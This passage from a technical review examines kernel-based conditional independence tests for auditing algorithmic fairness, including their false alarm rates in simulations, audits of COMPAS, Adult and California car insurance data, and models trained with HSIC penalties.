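The scenario with more false alarms also has fewer misses, for the same reason. When one feature drives both variables, the two regressions tend to make errors in the same places, and these correlated errors look like dependence. He and colleagues attribute the lower miss rate to them. Tuning the conditioning kernel slightly reduced false alarms in the shared scenario, probably because the kernel was no longer affected by the two irrelevant features. In the separate scenario, tuning could increase false alarms if the researchers stopped training the regressions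 too early.

### Comparing power fairly

A test that rejects too often under independence seems more powerful than it is. *GFCM* (2026), which proposes a test for mixtures of numerical and categorical data, therefore corrects the power of every test it compares. It matches each simulation with dependence to one without it, and sets each test's threshold so that the test rejects exactly 5% of the data sets without dependence. It compares six tests on samples of 2,000 observations and five on samples of 100,000, where the sixth would take too long, with 500 repetitions per setting. An auditor cannot make the same correction, because real data come with no matching data set in which independence holds. Corrected power therefore shows which statistic best separates dependence from independence, but not how often an auditor's test will be right.

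In the hardest simulation by Pogodin and colleagues, X contains 40 features, and one variable depends on the square of a weighted sum of them. The researchers averaged the results over five random sets of weights, with 200 test observations. KCI and SplitKCI did not reach the desired error rate but did far better than the GCM and the corrected RBPT2. A version of CIRCE with Gaussian kernels did best overall, although CIRCE was the weakest kernel test on the circle.

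In the dependent version, the correlation between the two variables given X is only 0.10. Even with exact regressions, the GCM would detect it in about 29% of samples of 200. If a test rejects much more often than this, most of the excess comes from regression errors.

### Different regressions and simulated attributes

If regression errors cause most false alarms, better regressions should reduce them. In *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure*, Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez (2026) argue that kernel tests rely too heavily on kernel ridge regression, which is slow to tune and makes the tests unreliable when untuned. Their test, GKCM, works with any regression method that can predict kernel features. In their simulations, GKCM with tree-based regressions frequently had fewer false alarms than existing tests and similar or higher power.

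GKCM omits the conditioning kernel because Bergen and colleagues expect it to increase false alarms in finite samples. GKCM can still detect differences in spread, but it misses dependence that cancels across values of X, as in the sin(βX) example. An auditor who suspects that a model favours women in some departments and men in others would need KCI, despite its higher risk of false alarms.

Other tests use a generative model to simulate one variable given X, much as the conditional randomization test does. *Score-based Generative Modeling for Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) compares several of these. Most performed well when the relationships were linear or S-shaped, but some performed poorly with other functions. DGCIT, which uses generative networks, often produced too many false alarms, while a classifier-based test called CCIT had low power. The paper's own test controlled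 false alarms and kept high power across the functions tried. The comparison also checks whether p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under independence, as they should be. This matters because a test can have the right false alarm rate at the 5% level and still give misleading p-values elsewhere. The generative test GCIT did poorly on this check.

For continuous monitoring, He and Sutherland report that their sequential version of KCI usually had substantially fewer false alarms than earlier methods, with competitive power.

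### Simulated rankings

In *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026) simulated rankings of 1,000 people to evaluate Condor, a fairness audit method that measures the distance correlation between residualised kernel features. One setting had five legitimate features and two protected attributes, and the other had ten and five.

Two parameters between 0 and 1 control the data. The first, γ, determines how much the legitimate features overlap with the protected attributes:

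X = γT + (1 − γ)A′ + noise,

where T contains simulated skills generated separately from A, and A′ is a version of A with as many dimensions as X. The second, β, sets the direct influence of A on the score that determines the ranking:

score = (1 − β) × s(X) + β × s(A) + noise,

where s(X) and s(A) are equally weighted sums. When β = 0, A can affect the ranking only through X, so conditional independence holds. A higher β gives A more direct influence.

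Ferrara and colleagues compared Condor with three other methods. Partial distance correlation replaces each ordinary correlation in the partial correlation formula with a distance correlation. Conditional mutual information measures how much A reveals about the ranking once X is known. The third method was KCI. They report these results:

| Method | β = 0 (no direct influence) | β above 0 |
|---|---|---|
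| Condor | high p-values | low or borderline p-values at every γ |
| KCI | two false alarms in the larger setting | failed at γ = 1 in the smaller setting |
| Partial distance correlation | false alarms except at γ = 0 | rejected |
| Conditional mutual information | similar to Condor | similar to Condor |

Each cell in these heatmaps shows a p-value, not a rejection rate, and the paper reports no repetitions, so the results cannot establish any method's false alarm rate or power. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will raise at least two false alarms on five independent data sets about 2% of the time. KCI's two false alarms are therefore a reason for suspicion, but confirming a problem would require repeated simulations.

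The paper also describes the case γ = 1 in two conflicting ways. According to the description of the simulation, γ = 1 makes X independent of A, but according to the discussion of the results, it means that X contains all the information in A, so a good test should find conditional independence. The doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* reprints both accounts.

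The formula supports the first account, because the term with A′ disappears at γ = 1. A then affects the ranking directly whenever β is above 0, and X contains no information about A, so a test should reject independence. Condor's low p-values at γ = 1 are therefore correct under the first account, but they would be errors under the second. KCI's reported failure is ambiguous in the same way. If Ferrara and colleagues judged KCI by the second account, they counted it as failing because it rejected independence, which is the correct result according to the formula.

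The methods also differ in both their dependence measure and how they compute p-values. Condor and conditional mutual information, which performed best, both used a conditional randomization test, whereas KCI used a weighted chi-squared sum and partial distance correlation used a permutation test. Condor's advantage could therefore come from how it sets the threshold rather than from distance correlation. Running KCI with the same randomization test would separate the two explanations. The GCM would also have been a useful comparison, because the scores are linear in both X and A, which suits a covariance-based test.

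### Sample size, dimension and effect size

The simulations with a known design and repeated runs differ widely in their false alarm rates:

| Simulation | Features in X | Observations tested | Repetitions | KCI's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 to 5 | 200 or 400 | 1,000 | close to 5% |
| Pogodin and colleagues, circle | 2 | 100 | 100 × 100 | too many with auxiliary data for Ŷ only |
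| He and colleagues, one feature | 1 | 200 | 500 | too many at some bandwidths with 200 training observations |
| He and colleagues, shared feature | 3 | 200 | 100 | 21% |
| He and colleagues, separate features | 3 | 200 | 100 | 10% |

The strength of X's effect is a more likely explanation for these differences than the number of features. KCI controlled false alarms with five features in the oldest study but not with one in a later study. In the simulation with one feature, X explains 95% of the variance of one variable and 99.8% of the other. With so little noise left, even a small regression error is large by comparison. The studies also differ in how they tuned the regressions and set the thresholds, so the simulations cannot isolate a single cause.

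More features reduce power, as the oldest study found, and make accurate regressions harder to fit. More training data reduced false alarms in the studies that varied it. More test data increases power but also makes the remaining regression errors easier to detect.

Most of the simulated dependence is far stronger than an auditor should expect. On the circle, Ŷ and A share all of the noise in one coordinate. In the sin(βX) simulations with β of 2 or 3, the conditional correlation has a typical size of about 0.7. The earlier example of a €600 pay gap with a standard deviation of €8,000 corresponds to a correlation of 0.04 when the groups are equal in size. High power with 200 simulated observations is therefore little evidence that an audit of 200 employees could detect a realistic pay gap. Even with exact regressions, the auditor would need 2,700 employees, as in the earlier example, to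 detect the €600 gap half the time.

### From simulated data to an audit

The false alarm rates may not carry over either, because legitimate features rarely predict sex as well as X predicts A in these simulations. If X explains 99% of the variance of both variables, and each regression leaves 5% of X's effect in the residuals with the same pattern of errors, the residuals have a correlation of about 0.20 under conditional independence. A test with 200 observations would then raise a false alarm roughly 80% of the time.

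In the salary example from the previous section, where women made up 60% of the less experienced half of the firm and 40% of the other half, experience explains 4% of the variance in sex and 28% of the variance in predictions. Regressions that failed to remove 5% of each effect would create a correlation of 0.0003. Weak effects are harder to estimate, so the regressions may leave a larger share, but even the inaccurate ones in that example produced a correlation of only 0.013. Simulations in which X explains almost everything therefore probably exaggerate the risk of false alarms for an audit by sex with a few hundred employees. The risk is greater for ethnicity if X includes a close proxy, such as a detailed address, and for any attribute when the auditor tests a very large number of people.

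Simulated data also lack many complications of real records. The researcher includes every relevant feature in X, records it without error and draws each observation independently. In a real firm, X may omit working hours, job grades may reflect biased promotions, and employees in the same team may receive similar predictions. If a model's predictions differ between the sexes only because of working hours, and the auditor left working hours out of X, the test would still reject the model, even if its false alarm rate was 5% in every simulation.

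## Audits of real and partly simulated data

In a real audit, nobody knows the right answer, so researchers who want to check a test on real records have to alter them so that part of the answer is known. Ferrara and colleagues mixed a known amount of bias into rankings of real people to test Condor, their method for auditing rankings. Pogodin and colleagues shuffled car insurance prices among neighbourhoods with similar accident risk. Both groups also ran their tests on unaltered data, where the results are much harder to judge.

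### How Condor works

Condor is meant for an auditor who can see a ranking, the legitimate features X and the protected attributes A, but cannot query the algorithm that produced the ranking. Here Ŷ is a person's position in the ranking. Ferrara and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Compute the kernel matrices K for the positions, L for the protected attributes and K_X for the legitimate features.
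2. Residualise K and L with the matrix P = I − K_X(K_X + nεI)⁻¹, where ε is 0.001 by default. This gives K̃ = PKP and L̃ = PLP.
3. Turn the similarities into squared distances, Dᵢⱼ = K̃ᵢᵢ + K̃ⱼⱼ − 2K̃ᵢⱼ, and do the same for L̃.
4. Double-centre both distance matrices by multiplying them on each side by the centring matrix H.
5. Multiply the two centred matrices entry by entry and add up the products. Divide by the square root of the product of the two sums obtained by pairing each matrix with itself. The resulting score lies between 0 and 1.
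6. Run the conditional randomization test with 1,000 artificial sets of attributes, drawn from a fitted model of A given X. The p-value is the share of artificial scores at least as high as the real one.

Ferrara and colleagues call the score a distance correlation, but a little algebra shows that it is a normalised HSIC. Let d be the column of diagonal entries of K̃. The distance matrix is then

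D = d1ᵀ + 1dᵀ − 2K̃.

Since H1 = 0, centring removes the first two terms and leaves HDH = −2HK̃H. The same holds for L̃. The factors of −2 cancel in step 5, so

score = trace(K̃HL̃H) / √(trace(K̃HK̃H) × trace(L̃HL̃H)).

Steps 3 and 4 therefore only convert the kernels to distances and back. The formula that Ferrara and colleagues give for KCI has the same numerator, and they normalise it too. If Condor and KCI lead to different conclusions, the cause must be the software, its settings or the way each test computes its p-value.

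Neither formula contains a conditioning kernel, so both miss dependence that cancels across values of X, as in the earlier example of sales and engineering. The original KCI includes X in one of its kernels, so KCI could detect this pattern if the comparison software follows the original instead of the printed formula.

With an equality kernel on a single categorical feature, P removes a fraction q/(q + 0.001) of the average for a category that contains a fraction q of the people. This is 99% for a category with a tenth of the people, 91% for one with a hundredth and 50% for one with a thousandth. More data does not improve these figures, because the ridge term nε in step 2 grows with the sample. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the score tends to zero under conditional independence, but their proof assumes that the estimated residual features converge to the true ones, which a fixed ε does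 not guarantee.

Step 6 largely makes up for this. The artificial attributes go through the same imperfect residualising as the real ones, so they keep the same traces of X and raise the threshold accordingly. A weighted chi-squared threshold makes no such allowance. The test still depends on an accurate model of A given X. (Step 6 also omits the usual added 1, so even with a perfect model the false alarm rate can reach 51/1,001, or 5.1%.)

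Condor is slow on large data sets. Ferrara and colleagues estimate that each artificial draw takes about n³ operations, or roughly 10¹⁷ for 1,000 draws with the 48,842 people in one of their data sets. They suggest approximating the kernels. For sex or race, L depends only on the group indicators, so the auditor can get an exact result by residualising one column per group instead of the whole matrix. With two groups, this takes about 5 × 10¹² operations for the same 1,000 draws.

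### Adding a known bias to real records

Ferrara and colleagues used two data sets for their partly simulated rankings. Adult contains US census records, including whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of 6,172 criminal defendants, originally used to study a tool that predicts reoffending. For each person, they predicted the outcome with two fitted scores, s(X) from the legitimate features and s(A) from the protected attributes. As in their simulated rankings, they then combined the scores, weighting s(X) by 1 − β and s(A) by β, and added noise. The features and their correlations with A are real, while β again sets the direct influence of A.

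Condor, KCI and partial distance correlation gave similar results for the real protected attributes, rejecting independence more often as β rose. Conditional mutual information did not show this pattern, although it had done about as well as Condor on fully simulated data. These results give no reason to prefer Condor to KCI.

The case for Condor depends on a control in which Ferrara and colleagues replaced the protected attribute with random noise. Condor gave high p-values at every β, whereas KCI and partial distance correlation rejected independence. If the ranking did not depend on the noise, these rejections were false positives. The threshold or the software is a more likely cause than regression bias, which is unlikely here because it arises when both regressions miss some effect of X, and X has no effect on the noise.

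The control may also be flawed. The ranking formula includes s(A), so if the noise replaced A there as well, the ranking at high β really did depend on the noise, and rejecting was correct. Partial distance correlation also rejected, which hints at this flaw because its permutation test would be exact if the software shuffled a column of noise unrelated to everything else. One unlucky column, reused for every β, may instead have made both tests reject by chance. Repeating the control with several hundred fresh columns, kept out of the ranking formula, would settle the question.

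### Two tests and a causal reading

Ferrara and colleagues combine Condor with an ordinary HSIC test of Ŷ against A and interpret each pair of results causally. They assume that X affects the ranking but not vice versa, and that nothing causes A. The last column of the table below adds other explanations for the same results.

| Ŷ and A | Ŷ and A given X | Interpretation of Ferrara and colleagues | Other possible explanation |
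|---|---|---|---|
| independent | independent | no influence | both tests lack power |
| independent | dependent | impossible | direct and indirect influences cancel |
| dependent | independent | indirect influence through X | the conditional test lacks power |
| dependent | dependent | direct influence | an unmeasured cause affects both X and the outcome |

The supposedly impossible combination can easily arise. Suppose women at a firm have more experience than men, which adds €1,000 to their predicted salaries on average, but the model also subtracts €1,000 from every woman's prediction. If the spread of experience is the same for both sexes, the predictions have the same distribution for men and women. Yet each woman's prediction is €1,000 below that of a man with the same experience. An auditor who dismissed this result as impossible would miss clear discrimination.

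A more serious problem with the interpretation of the last row is that the proof leaves out causes the auditor has not measured. Suppose half of the men and half of the women at a firm are highly skilled, but skill is not recorded. All highly skilled employees hold a senior grade. Among the rest, the firm promotes half of the men and none of the women. It pays seniors €60,000 and juniors €40,000, plus €4,000 for high skill, regardless of sex.

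All of the senior women are highly skilled, compared with two thirds of the senior men. Senior women therefore earn €64,000 on average and senior men about €62,700, while juniors of both sexes earn €40,000. Across the firm, men average €57,000 and women €52,000. Pay depends on sex both overall and given grade, so a reader using the table's third column would conclude that sex influences pay directly, when it does so only through promotion. Worse, the gap among seniors favours women, although the firm discriminates against them.

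Conditioning on grade creates this dependence because grade is a collider, meaning that it is affected by both sex and skill. Among seniors, knowing that someone is a woman therefore gives some information about her skill.

An auditor can rule out this problem for an actual model whose inputs, apart from A, are all in X, because an unmeasured cause can then affect the output only through X. The rankings with added bias meet this condition, but recorded salaries almost never do. The assumption that nothing causes A is also doubtful for race, because a child's race depends on the parents' race, which may also have affected the family's wealth.

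The rankings with added bias also show how much the interpretation depends on statistical power. In COMPAS, every method returned "no influence" when β was below 0.5, which Ferrara and colleagues count as correct. As β rose, some results changed to indirect influence and then to direct influence. The relationship between A and X in the records does not change with β, and any β above zero adds a direct influence. The results therefore changed because the signal grew stronger, not because the causal structure changed.

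### Five data sets without an algorithm

For their final experiment, Ferrara and colleagues used the outcome recorded in each of five data sets as the ranking:

| Data set | People | Legitimate features | Ranking by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 12 | high income |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 9 | reoffending |
| Law school | 20,798 | 2 | success in law school |
| Student performance | 1,044 | 30 | academic performance |
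| Stress level | 50,000 | 9 | stress |

Each data set has two protected attributes. The audits classified most of them as having no influence, but classified race in the Adult data set as having a direct influence on the ranking.

No model produced the rankings, although Ferrara and colleagues describe these tests as audits of black-box models. In the notation used here, they tested the recorded outcomes for Y ⊥ A given X. The finding about race in Adult is therefore evidence of a difference in income that the 12 features don't explain. Local wages, inherited wealth and the quality of a person's schooling could all affect both income and features such as occupation, so the example of the unrecorded skill applies directly. Adult records only whether income exceeds $50,000, so a ranking based on it has two levels and needs a rule for breaking ties.

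The findings of no influence are also weak evidence in the smaller data sets. With 1,044 students split evenly between two groups, even a covariance test with perfect regressions would miss a gap of 0.12 standard deviations about half the time. The real test is even less reliable because it estimates the effects of 30 features from so few students.

### Car insurance and minority neighbourhoods

In 2017, the news organisation ProPublica investigated car insurance prices in California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas and concluded that they were higher in minority neighbourhoods than in white neighbourhoods with the same risk. Insurers had long justified such differences by citing a higher risk of accidents, so the dispute is about conditional independence, that is, whether the price still depends on the racial make-up of a neighbourhood given its risk.

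Ritov and colleagues tested data from nine major insurers in California for dependence on a protected attribute. They measured risk by the state's figure for average loss, which reflects an insurer's cost of covering a car in a given zip code. One test used the percentage of minority residents as the protected attribute, and another used whether the zip code is officially underserved. The two tests gave different results for one insurer, Progressive.

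Progressive's prices depended on the minority percentage at the 5% significance level, but sometimes not on a yes-or-no indicator of whether that percentage exceeded a cut-off. Ritov and colleagues explain that using a cut-off permits discrimination within each group. With a cut-off of 60%, for example, an insurer could charge a neighbourhood with 55% minority residents more than one with 5%, and a comparison across the cut-off might not reveal it. The official "underserved" label also differs from this cut-off, since it applies to only 33% of the zip codes with more than 60% minority residents.

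In *Conditional independence testing under misspecified inductive biases*, Polo, Sun and Banerjee (2023) used the ProPublica data to check false alarm rates. They divided the neighbourhoods into 20 clusters of similar risk and shuffled the prices within each cluster, separately for each company and state. After shuffling, the price depends on risk only through the cluster, so it is independent of the minority indicator given risk. They averaged the rejection rates over 48 random seeds.

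Pogodin and colleagues repeated this check with kernel tests. They classified a neighbourhood as minority if more than 66% of its residents were non-white in California and Texas, or more than 50% in Illinois and Missouri. KCI and SplitKCI rejected the null hypothesis close to the intended 5% of the time. CIRCE was slightly less accurate. RBPT2, the test from Polo and colleagues that compares two predictions, rejected it less than 5% of the time.

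This is some of the best evidence that KCI can control false alarms on real data. The conditioning variable is a single number, which makes the regressions fairly easy. However, shuffling also removes any relationship between price and risk within a cluster, which a regression has to capture in the real data.

On the unshuffled data, KCI, SplitKCI, CIRCE, the GCM and a bias-corrected version of RBPT2 all rejected independence in all four states. The original RBPT2 and a related test, RBPT, rejected it in every state except California. Since the original RBPT2 is known to reject too rarely, its failure to reject in California is weak evidence that prices there were fair.

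Agreement among the other tests doesn't prove discrimination, since they could all share the same problem, such as repeated neighbourhoods in the data. Pogodin and colleagues checked false alarm rates for each company separately but merged the companies' data for the final tests. If the merged file has one row per company for each zip code, the same neighbourhoods appear many times. Treating these rows as independent inflates the false alarm rate, as in the earlier example of employees with several annual records.

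Errors in the measure of risk could also produce a rejection. Suppose an insurer charges exactly the true expected cost, which averages $100 more in minority neighbourhoods, and that a fifth of the variation in measured risk within each group of neighbourhoods is noise. Minority and other neighbourhoods with the same measured risk will still differ by about $20 in true cost, and therefore in price. With enough data, a correct test would reject, although the insurer based its prices only on cost. Pogodin and colleagues warn that unknown confounding variables can cause conditional dependence, and call for tests that are easier to interpret.

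### A weaker regression and lower p-values

Regression errors can change the test's result on real data too, as He and colleagues showed with UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age. They repeated an earlier experiment that hid one region of the face, such as the eyes, and tested whether the full photograph still helped to predict age once the masked one was known. The masked photograph plays the role of X. The experiment is not a fairness audit, because age is the variable being predicted, but the test is a version of KCI with a linear kernel on age.

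The earlier experiment used a neural network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, to predict age from the masked photograph. Its p-values stayed above 5%, which suggested that none of the hidden regions was essential. He and colleagues then trained the same network from random starting values. It predicted age less accurately, and the p-values fell for every region.

Nobody knows the right conclusion. Hiding part of a face probably removes at least a little information about age, so the lower p-values could support the correct one. But they fell because the weaker network left more of the effect of X in the residuals, not because the photographs contained new evidence.

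The same could happen when an auditor conditions on text, such as the performance reviews discussed earlier. Auditors should therefore report how accurate their regressions are and repeat the test with a more accurate one if they can. If the p-value rises as the regression improves, the original rejection is suspect.

### Screening features before training

Some researchers use HSIC even earlier, to decide which features deserve a fairness audit at all. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023), in *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, measured how strongly the recorded outcome Y depends on each feature in four data sets. They used NOCCO, the version of HSIC that rescales the kernel features, and flagged a candidate feature as sensitive if its score was at least the median for all features in the data set:

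| Data set | Median score | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.064 | marital status, relationship | age, gender, race |
| COMPAS | 0.039 | race, age | sex |
| Law school | 0.064 | race | sex |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.279 | none | sex, education, marriage |

Pelegrina and colleagues then trained random forests and compared error rates and accuracy between groups. Features with higher scores tended to have larger gaps. They conclude that some features usually considered sensitive do not lead to unequal results, and that developers should therefore be free to use them.

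That conclusion goes too far, because the score depends heavily on group size. For a binary feature and a binary outcome, each centred kernel matrix has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so NOCCO is the squared correlation, slightly reduced by the ridge term. Suppose a quarter of the people in a data set have high incomes, and a minority makes up 10% of the data set. Even if nobody in the minority had a high income, the squared correlation would be only 0.037. This is below Adult's threshold of 0.064, so the screening would not flag the minority.

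The threshold also depends on the other columns in the data set. In the Taiwanese data, records of past payments predict default so well that they raise the median to 0.279, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.53 for a binary feature. Deleting some of those columns could cause the method to flag sex or education, even though the differences between the groups would be the same.

Race had a very low NOCCO score in the Adult dataset, but Condor still flagged it. The two results are compatible because a weak dependence can be statistically significant in a large sample. For example, a correlation of 0.05 gives a NOCCO score of at most 0.0025, but in a sample of 48,842 people that correlation is 11 standard errors from zero. Condor also conditions on the other features, unlike the NOCCO screening.

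Screening one feature at a time misses the effects of combinations. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2024), in *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features*, therefore compute NOCCO for every possible set of features. They then divide the total among the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In COMPAS, a given number of prior offences means something different for a young defendant than for an older one. The number of prior offences scores 0.171 on its own and age scores 0.075, but together they score 0.298, which is more than the sum of their separate scores.

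In COMPAS, ranking protected attributes by Shapley value gave the same order as ranking them by the gap in a trained model's accuracy. This is weak evidence because there were only three attributes (age, race and sex), and two random orderings of three items agree one time in six. For six attributes in Adult, the rank correlation was 0.94, which is stronger evidence. The number of feature sets doubles with each extra feature. Adult's 12 features give 4,096 sets, which took about five hours to evaluate on a laptop.

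### Who decides which features are legitimate

Ferrara and colleagues count 12 of the 14 features in Adult as legitimate and the other two as protected, so apparently they treat every unprotected feature as legitimate. That includes relationship, whose categories include husband and wife, although being a husband is not a proper reason for a higher salary. Pelegrina and colleagues point out that knowing someone is a husband also reveals his sex. Once the auditor conditions on relationship, husbands and wives contribute almost nothing to a test for dependence on sex, because there are hardly any women among the husbands or men among the wives to compare them with.

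The number of prior offences is a harder case. In COMPAS, Black defendants have 4.24 priors on average and white defendants 2.29. Race scores 0.081 alone, but adding it to the number of priors raises the score by only 0.037, from 0.171 to 0.208. An auditor who accepts priors as legitimate is therefore testing for less than half of the original dependence. This is reasonable if the number of priors reflects only behaviour, but if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the auditor will miss part of the discrimination the audit is meant to find.

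Education raises the same question. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, the doctoral thesis that includes Condor, uses education as an example of a legitimate feature that can explain a difference between men and women. Whether education is legitimate depends on the job and on who had access to it.

Pelegrina and colleagues leave such decisions to practitioners and subject experts, and treat a high score only as a reason to look more closely. But experts may have their own interests. An insurer would like every variable that predicts claims to count as legitimate, while residents of a neighbourhood may object to variables that stand in for race. California's figures for average loss at least gave Ritov and colleagues a measure of risk that the insurers hadn't chosen for the audit.

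A longer list of legitimate features can count against the company. In the promotion example, conditioning on grade created a dependence that the pay rule did not contain. Before seeing any results, an auditor could therefore agree with the company and the people affected on a short list and a longer one, then publish the results for both. If the test rejects independence only with the short list, the extra features in the longer list may explain the dependence, and the dispute is then about whether those features are legitimate. If it rejects only with the longer list, the auditor should check for influences that cancel each other out and for unmeasured causes before accusing anyone of discrimination.

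## Models trained to lower HSIC

A developer can train a model to predict the outcome while keeping HSIC low. Experiments with such models also test HSIC itself, because researchers can check whether another method still finds dependence on A after training has lowered HSIC.

### The penalty and its solution

Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Kernel Learning*, introduced the approach for regression. In the notation used here, they choose the prediction function f that minimises

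mean((Y − Ŷ)²) + λ‖f‖² + η HSIC(Ŷ, A).

The weight λ limits the complexity of f, and η sets how strongly the objective penalizes dependence. When η = 0, the method is ordinary kernel ridge regression.

With a linear kernel on the predictions, HSIC equals ŷᵀL̃ŷ/n², where ŷ is the column of predictions and L̃ = HLH is the centred kernel matrix for A. Every term is then quadratic, so the developer can find the minimum by setting the derivative to zero. Let G be the kernel matrix on the model's inputs, and write ŷ = Gα. The solution is

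α = (G + nλI + (η/n) L̃G)⁻¹ y.

Trying another value of η only means solving this system again. (Pérez-Suay and colleagues print the last product in the opposite order in their main formula, but in this order in the proof that follows.)

A very simple model shows what the penalty does. Suppose men earn €5,000 more than women on average, and the model can only make one prediction per sex. With the equality kernel on A and λ = 0, the gap between the two predictions becomes

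€5,000 / (1 + 2ηp(1 − p)),

where p is the share of women. With η = 18, the gap is €500 if the groups are the same size and about €1,180 if women make up a tenth of the workforce. The same penalty therefore does less for a small group.

Li and colleagues, including Pérez-Suay, corrected this with a normalised penalty. It rescales the features of A but not those of Ŷ, so the model can still be solved in one step. With a universal kernel on A, the penalty equals the part of the predictions' variance that A can explain. In the example, the gap becomes €5,000/(1 + η) whatever the share of women. In 50 simulated trials with 700 training observations each, the normalised penalty gave a better trade-off between error and dependence, whether they measured dependence by HSIC or mutual information.

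All of these penalties act on predictions, not residuals. If men's actual salaries average €5,000 more than women's but the predictions have the same average for both sexes, men's average residual is €5,000 higher than women's. The more successful the penalty is, the more likely an audit of HSIC(R, A) is to reject independence. To make the residuals independent of A, a developer has to put R in the penalty, as in the HSIC regression losses described earlier, but with A in place of the inputs.

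### What the penalty costs

Li and colleagues simulated an outcome that was independent of A, then biased the recorded values upwards for people with a positive A and downwards for the others. Leaving A out of a Gaussian process model reduced the correlation between its predictions and A only from 0.39 to 0.32, while a penalty with η = 200 reduced it to 0.01. The share of variance explained fell from 61% to 40% for the recorded outcomes but rose from 36% to 53% for the true ones, so a useful penalty can look harmful when accuracy is measured on biased records.

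With real data, the developer sees only the recorded outcomes. When Li and colleagues predicted violent crime rates in US communities with race as the protected attribute, the penalty cut their unfairness score from 0.050 to 0.0024 and raised the typical error from 0.63 to 0.77.

Pérez-Suay and colleagues got their best kernel results when the model also received A as an input, which lets it offset A's influence directly. Using A as an input isn't always legal, however. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* that EU insurers may not use gender as a pricing input. Their penalty needs A only during training.

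*FairSplit* applies the penalty to a neural network's embedding, the list of numbers that its last layer uses to make a prediction. Training splits the embedding into two parts, lowering the HSIC between the first part and A and raising it for the second. The classifier uses only the first part. Shkabrii and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary network and with one that penalises HSIC between predictions and A. For each method, they considered only versions that retained at least 95% of the ordinary network's average precision, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. From these, they chose the version with the smallest gap in positive predictions.

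The table gives averages over five runs, in percentage points, with sex as the protected attribute. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to predict whether someone had labelled a face attractive. In Adult, it was to predict a high income.

| Data and model | Average precision | Gap in positive predictions | Same gap among true positives | Gap at the worst threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
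| CelebA, ordinary | 84.5 | 52.8 | 36.8 | 53.4 |
| CelebA, HSIC on predictions | 81.3 | 23.9 | 3.3 | 27.0 |
| CelebA, FairSplit | 80.4 | 18.3 | 2.6 | 19.6 |
| Adult, ordinary | 76.7 | 19.4 | 9.3 | 36.6 |
| Adult, HSIC on predictions | 73.0 | 1.9 | 27.8 | 11.2 |
| Adult, FairSplit | 72.9 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 19.8 |

Both penalties nearly eliminated the gap in positive predictions between men and women on Adult. But the penalty on predictions tripled the gap among people who actually had high incomes. This is probably because fewer women than men have high incomes, so equalising the overall rates meant selecting high-earning women more often than high-earning men. An auditor testing for equalized odds would find this model worse than the ordinary one.

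Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the groups' true rates differ. Shkabrii and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhao and Gordon that the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference in true rates minus the gap in positive predictions. For FairSplit on CelebA, this minimum is 40.0 − 18.3 = 21.7 points. In another experiment that varied only the difference in true rates, from 5 to 45 points, the loss in average precision rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points.

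### Mixed attributes and rival measures

FairCOCCO, which Liu and colleagues built from NOCCO, is a fairness measure normalised to lie between 0 and 1. Their training penalty for equalized odds is a version that conditions on Y. On Adult, it reduced the gap in true positive rates between groups from 19 to 4 points, while accuracy fell from 84% to 83%. A penalty based on maximal correlation reduced the gap to 8 points, with 82% accuracy. An older method based on a linear approximation of the loss reduced the gap more than FairCOCCO did, to 1 point, with 81% accuracy.

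With several protected attributes, part of FairCOCCO's advantage appears only when measured by its own score. In a data set of law students, the score for race was 0.01 with FairCOCCO and 0.03 with a penalty based on mutual information, but the gap was 4 points with both. In credit card data, training lowered the score for education from 0.04 to 0.00, but the gap stayed at 2 points. The gap is a cruder measure, since Liu and colleagues split non-binary attributes at the median to compute it, but it was not used in training. FairCOCCO was more accurate on the law student data, at 89% compared with 86%.

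Lee and colleagues use distance covariance as their penalty, which is equivalent to HSIC with a particular kernel. The computation it requires grows with n², compared with n³ for an exact FairCOCCO calculation. One of their two penalties handles several attributes by joining them into a single vector. On COMPAS, a penalty that distinguished only white from non-white defendants reduced the gap between those two groups but left differences between the sexes and among the ethnic groups it had merged. Penalising the full set of attributes made average predictions more similar across all combinations of sex and ethnicity. They choose the strength of the penalty using a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' distributions of predictions, which also gives a partial check on the result.

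Maximal correlation is the highest correlation that any function of Ŷ can have with any function of A. It is zero only under independence, and unlike HSIC it doesn't change with the units or give less weight to fine-scale differences. But it is hard to estimate from a sample. If every person in the sample has a different age, some function of age reproduces the predictions exactly, so the sample value is 1 even under independence. Researchers therefore restrict which functions are allowed. *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) says that no accurate way of estimating the measure for continuous attributes is known.

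*Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) estimates maximal correlation using only polynomial functions. Giuliani and Lombardi trained networks to keep this estimate below a limit, then measured it again on validation data. On Adult, with a limit of 0.2, it was 0.19 in both training and validation. On the much smaller crime data set, with a limit of 0.3, it rose from 0.28 in training to 0.37 in validation. When neural networks learned the functions instead, it rose from 0.30 to 0.46. They did not train a model on HSIC, so the results can't be used to rank the two measures, but a flexible model could overfit an HSIC penalty in the same way.

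### Why a low HSIC after training is weak evidence

Ordinarily, a low HSIC on fresh data is some evidence against strong dependence, because training did not push the dependence into forms that the chosen kernel detects poorly. This reasoning no longer holds when the model is trained to lower HSIC, because training then favours any change that lowers the penalty without losing much accuracy, and not all such changes reduce dependence.

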